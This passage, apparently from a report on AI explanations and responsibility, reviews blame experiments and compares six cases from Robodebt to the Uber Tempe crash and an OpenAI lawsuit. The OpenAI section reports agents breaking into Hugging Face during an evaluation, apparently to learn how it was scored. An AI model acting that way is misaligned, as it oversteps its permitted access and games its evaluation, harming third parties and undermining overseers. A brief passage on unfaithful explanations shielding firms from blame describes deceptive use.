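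The explanation about experience made no clear difference to how much people blamed the developer, Systemy or the AI system. The explanation about Taylor's sex raised blame for the developer and Systemy, but not for the AI system. The other two experiments, in which a hospital's system gave low priority to a patient with worrying symptoms, had broadly similar results. In some versions the patient died after waiting eight hours, which raised blame for everyone, most of all the hospital.

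The combined result is fairly strong evidence against a large general effect. The three experiments had about 380 people for each kind of explanation, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. But the explanations were single sentences in invented stories, and participants judged someone else's misfortune. An earlier experiment, which Lima and colleagues cite, did find that people blamed a machine's user less when the machine explained its mistake.

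In the experiments, participants who wrote that the AI system was to blame, or stressed its part in the decision, also blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did. This casts doubt on the idea that blaming software shifts blame away from its developer. However, the finding is only a correlation, and some people may simply blame everyone more readily.

Although the experiment included no unfaithful explanations, its results show how one could protect a company from blame. Suppose Systemy's software had rejected Taylor because of her sex but cited her lack of experience. People would have read the same explanation as the second group, which blamed the developer and Systemy no more than the group that got no explanation. The developer and Systemy would have avoided the extra blame that a true explanation brought.

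*The blame game* (Schneider, 2023), a master's thesis, also found no overall difference between explainable and black-box AI. Its 586 participants imagined that a portfolio manager and an AI system had jointly invested their money, and that after a year the portfolio had done better or worse than the market. They rated the manager and the AI from 1 to 9 on a scale that combined responsibility, accountability and control, so it measured more than blame. The manager scored slightly higher than the AI (6.83 against 6.59).

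After a loss, the average rating for the manager and the AI together was higher when the AI was explainable (6.88 against 6.53). This is weak evidence that explanations increase responsibility after a failure. It was one of four follow-up comparisons, and its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after the usual correction for that number. The underlying pattern also stopped being significant once Schneider allowed for factors such as trust in AI. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because 42.3% of participants failed a question about which type of AI they had read about.

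These experiments don't support the claim that explanations generally shift blame onto software. They didn't test the other half of Lima and colleagues' argument, that explanations make people blame the decision subject. Nobody asked participants how much Taylor was to blame for lacking experience, or whether the investors were to blame for their losses.

### A trial that would settle the question

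A better trial would vary whether the explanation is true separately from whether the decision is correct. Participants could do a paid task, and software would then decide who got a bonus. The researchers would know who had earned it and would set the software to refuse some of those people. Each person refused would get either a true explanation, a plausible false one, an empty one or none, and could give up part of their pay to appeal. Afterwards, the researchers would reveal the deception and pay everyone what they were owed.

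In an experiment reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave doctors false explanations of an AI's recommended insulin doses. They shuffled the contributions of the different factors without telling the doctors, and experts checked that the results didn't match any plausible case. Researchers running a trial about appeals would instead need to check that the false explanations were plausible, because believable ones are the most dangerous.

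The total number of appeals wouldn't be enough to judge an explanation, as these invented results show:

| Explanation | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Version A | 45% | 35% |
| Version B | 60% | 25% |

If half of the refusals are wrong, appeals fall from 55% to 40% with version A and to 42.5% with version B. Version A leaves more mistakes uncorrected, while version B deters only people who were correctly refused. The Dublin study's average scores couldn't show this difference.

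To measure blame, the researchers could show the same cases to mock jurors, people who act as a jury in an experiment. The mock jurors would rate how much blame the software, the developer, the deployer, the employee who approved the decision and the decision subject each deserve, and say separately who should pay compensation. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 390 people per group. Testing four kinds of explanation, each with right and wrong decisions, would require eight groups, or about 3,100 people. Testing whether an explanation has a different effect when the decision is wrong would take more.

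A lender could run part of this trial on applicants it refuses. It could randomly send each of them one of several truthful letters explaining the refusal, then ask an outside auditor to check the files of those who appealed and a sample of those who didn't. For each letter, the auditor could estimate how many people had another person's debt on their file by mistake but did not appeal.

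## What settled responsibility in actual cases

Mock jurors would judge blame from a short written case whose facts the researchers had already settled. When a real system does harm, a court, a regulator or an inquiry has to establish the facts first. The six cases below come from Australia, the United States and Europe. Each account covers what harm occurred, what explanation of the system was available, what evidence determined responsibility, and who bore the consequences.

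### A simple rule and a royal commission

Vredenburgh used Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that began in 2015, to show how knowing a rule can expose a mistake. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year. An expert who studied this method for the official inquiry noted in The Conversation that it is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

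According to The New Daily (2023), the Australian government's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims followed in 2020. The rule's simplicity helped, because anyone could compare it with the law without investigating a model. But understanding the rule didn't stop the scheme quickly. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of Australia's financial regulator, notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme until November 2019.

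The ruling established that the government had acted unlawfully, but not which ministers and officials had known that the debts were unreliable. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, began investigating that question in August 2022. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Some of the evidence indicated that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

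The findings about individuals concern what they knew and said. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission rejected as "untrue" former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. The commission also found that a former minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the scheme with statistics he "knew could not be right". No analysis of the averaging rule could have shown either. Both are findings of an inquiry, not court verdicts. In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended referring certain individuals for civil action or criminal prosecution, but it did not make their names public.

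The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, and only one calls for agencies to publish their algorithms. Several others deal with records of what officials know. For example, a proposal for a new policy would have to include any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law, and a department that left legal advice in draft would have to record why. Such records would make it easier to establish who knew what without another commission. This one had a budget of about A$30 million and called 115 witnesses, and a person contesting a loan refusal has no comparable means of investigating.

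### Software logs and the driver's phone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

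The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Police estimates of the car's braking imply that it could have stopped in a little over two seconds. But Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't correctly predict her path.

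The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to wait one second before emergency braking. The driver got no warning during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

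This is an unusually full explanation of what a system did, and it exposed decisions that people at Uber had made. Dividing responsibility between Uber and Vasquez required other evidence. A camera inside the car showed that she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that monitored the system, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Streaming service records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

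The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's set-up also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. If the results are right, the crash probably depended on both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's design, so a measure of causal share like Chockler and Halpern's wouldn't help to choose between them.

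The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Its chairman put more emphasis on the company, describing the crash in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that hadn't made safety its top priority. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. The best explanation of the crash therefore couldn't be used in the kind of case that might have decided Uber's liability, although a claimant could have sought the underlying data separately.

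The decision not to prosecute Uber came eight months before the NTSB's report. The local prosecutor had a conflict of interest because of earlier work with Uber, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". That question concerns the driver's conduct and can't be answered from a log of the software's classifications.

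Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* (Arizona State Law Journal). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019).

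Vasquez had neglected the main task of her job, so the case against her didn't depend on a misunderstanding of the technology, even though it looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, in which the operator takes the blame for a system's failure. The difference between her treatment and the company's is harder to defend. The public got a detailed account of the software's errors and of hers, but no reasons for the decision that the company had committed no crime.

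### Scores that nobody could check

The Houston teachers' case is the only one of the six in which a court decided a legal point because the explanation was inadequate. It concerns EVAAS, the secret rating software that Rubel and colleagues used as an example of agency laundering. The teachers' union and several teachers sued for an order against using the scores to dismiss people, and did not seek damages.

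In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas separated the question of whether the software had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The teachers' claim to a fair procedure depended on the first question. Under the US Constitution, a public school that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected contract must give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

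The district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils who counted towards their scores, but none of this let them check a score. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than a teacher would get, couldn't reproduce the results. A teacher would also have needed the data behind all the scores to verify one, because changing one teacher's data could change everyone else's score.

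The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. Their samples had been destroyed before the controllers could have them tested independently. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but an appeal court held that this wasn't enough. A general account of a method doesn't show that someone applied it correctly to a particular person. The same reasoning would count against a letter that described a credit model in general terms and gave the applicant no way to check the file.

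The district also argued that EVAAS scores were only one factor in a dismissal. The court rejected this because the district's own documents set a target of removing at least 85% of the teachers rated ineffective. The missing explanation mattered most, but ordinary records were needed to show how much the scores counted in practice.

The teachers only had to show that they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong, not that any score was wrong. Their other claims failed, including their claim that using the scores was irrational. Their own expert had agreed that a teacher's score was correlated with the teacher's effect on test results, and the law lets governments use "blunt tools". A checkable explanation would have removed the objection that succeeded, even if the scores remained a poor guide to good teaching.

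The ruling let the claim about procedure go forward without finally deciding it, and the district then settled. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, states that the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards legal costs. The software company kept its trade secrets, and the court didn't decide whether anyone deserved blame. The constitutional rule applies only to public bodies, so people applying to a private lender couldn't rely on it.

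### Inaccurate letters from a lender

Earnest, a student loan company, most resembles the lender in the loan example. Since 2014 it had used models that assessed applications in three stages, with "knockout rules" that rejected some people early, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the allegations.

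One allegation was that Earnest's refusal letters were inaccurate and prevented applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. On this view, a lender wrongs an applicant by giving an inaccurate reason for a refusal, even if the refusal itself was correct. This makes the lender responsible for the letter but doesn't settle whether anyone is responsible for the refusal.

The allegations about the refusals themselves rested mostly on other facts. One knockout rule automatically rejected people because of their immigration status. Another input was the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. Suppose two applicants have identical finances, but 4% of borrowers from one's college default and 12% from the other's. The second applicant could get a worse offer because former students of their college had defaulted more often. The Attorney General alleged that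 this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white applicants.

The second applicant could have learned about the college's default rate from an accurate letter, but not about the difference between groups, which someone would have to find by comparing many applications. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such differences and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. These are claims about what the company did before anyone applied. The lack of testing was part of the case against the lender here, although it can also weaken a claimant's case by leaving no results to disclose.

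Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as Ballard Spahr's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company, Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) explains. No court tested the evidence. The company agreed to stop using the default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the Attorney General. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the announcement mentions no payment to applicants and identifies no employee as at fault. The case is therefore better evidence of what a regulator looks for than of what happened at Earnest.

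### Deactivation without human review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. Uber suspended drivers if its systems flagged possible fraud or if customers rated them poorly, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. These drivers lost their income from the app. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber was fined because it had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and because it hadn't told drivers enough about them.

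The first ground didn't require an explanation of why the software suspected a particular driver. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, says that the decisions counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". A driver could have received a perfect explanation of the fraud score and still had a valid complaint that nobody had reviewed it. The finding also doesn't show that any driver was innocent, because Uber should have had a person review every case, including those where the software was right.

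The other ground for the 2026 fine was poor information, and the same regulator had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The later fine was much larger, but it covers both failings and regulators consider many factors when they set an amount, so the difference is only weak evidence that they treat missing review as more serious than missing information.

Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet made a final decision. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes the company as saying that it strongly disagrees and that its policies include human reviews. A record of who opened each file, when, and with what result could help establish whether such reviews happened in the disputed cases.

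*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites European guidelines under which human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a policy that only requires an employee to click "approve" wouldn't be enough. Draft Dutch guidance from 2025 adds that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when necessary, according to PPC Land. If reviewers had approved 9,990 of 10,000 deactivations after an average of eight seconds each, those figures would be better evidence about the quality of the review than any explanation on their screens.

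The fine came six years after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on the drivers' behalf in 2020. It does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim their lost income separately.

### A claim based on safeguards

California's suit against OpenAI involves much more advanced AI, but it too depends on what the company did beforehand. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

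California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). METR's account of the agents' aims could help the state if developers already knew that agents sometimes pursue their scores in unwanted ways. But the state would still have to show what OpenAI knew about this risk and did to contain it. No court has ruled on the claim, so the case shows only how a government has argued it.

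### The cases compared

| Case | Harm | Explanation available | Evidence on responsibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful debts | A simple rule, widely known | The law, documents and testimony | Settlement with victims; individuals referred |
| Tempe crash | A pedestrian's death | Detailed log of the software | Video, phone records, company procedures | Driver on probation; Uber settled with the family |
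| Houston teachers | Threat of unfair dismissal | General description, but no way to check a score | The missing check, and the district's own targets | Limits on use of the scores; legal costs |
| Earnest | Alleged unfair refusals and loan terms | Letters that were allegedly inaccurate | Alleged lack of testing, choice of inputs and rules | $2.5 million and new practices, with no admission |
| Uber drivers | Lost income | Too little information, according to the regulator | Lack of human review | Fine of €825 million, under appeal |
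| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | Study of the agents' behaviour and reasoning | Safeguards, still to be argued in court | None decided yet |

Explanations of the systems were most useful for showing that something was wrong. The averaging rule explained why Robodebt produced false debts, and investigators used the car's log to trace the misclassification of a pedestrian to design decisions at Uber. In Houston, in the allegations against Earnest and in one of the two grounds for the Dutch fine, the complaint was that the organisation had failed to explain properly. Explanations therefore mattered more than their strongest critics allow. But in all three cases the duty to explain came from existing law, and without that law a missing or inaccurate explanation would have had much less effect.

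Records and testimony did more to connect the harm to particular people and organisations than explanations of the software did. They showed what ministers had said, where a driver had been looking and how many teachers a district planned to remove. The evidence needed also depended on the question. The Tempe crash led to a safety report, a decision not to charge the company, a private settlement and a conviction, each of which dealt with a different question. A better explanation of the software would have improved the safety report but might not have changed the other three outcomes.

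The consequences didn't follow closely from the quality of the evidence. Four of the cases involved settlements, which can compensate people or change an organisation's practices without a court deciding who was at fault. The only criminal conviction was of an individual employee. The royal commission's investigation of individuals was by far the most thorough, but it began only in 2022, after the government had agreed to pay.

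### How far a few cases can support a general claim

These cases are a poor sample of decisions made with AI. They are well known because they led to public inquiries, lawsuits or large fines, which most explanations never do. If a refusal letter prompts an applicant to find a stranger's debt on their credit file, and the lender corrects the decision the next day, no court or inquiry records the case. The sample therefore leaves out many cases in which an explanation may have worked best. It also leaves out harms that nobody noticed, perhaps because a convincing explanation discouraged people from complaining.

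Responsibility did not depend on a post-hoc explanation of the LIME or SHAP kind in any of the six cases. Robodebt used plain arithmetic, Uber's engineers could replay their car's data, and Houston's teachers had no access to the calculation. The cases therefore can't show whether a court would find a feature attribution helpful in deciding who was at fault. Two of the six also involve the same company, and the outcomes in the last two could still change.

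In the first five cases, no explanation of a system settled responsibility by itself. Even a random sample of five would show little about how often explanations do so. If they settled responsibility in 45% of all cases, a random sample of five would still include no such case about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

A few cases can still disprove claims about what always or never happens. Robodebt shows that a clear explanation of a system does not always reveal who is to blame, and Houston shows that explanations can matter to a legal outcome. To find out which pattern is more common, researchers could take every complaint about automated refusals that one regulator received in a year, including those that lenders resolved privately. They could record what prompted each complaint, what evidence showed the mistake and what evidence identified who had made it.
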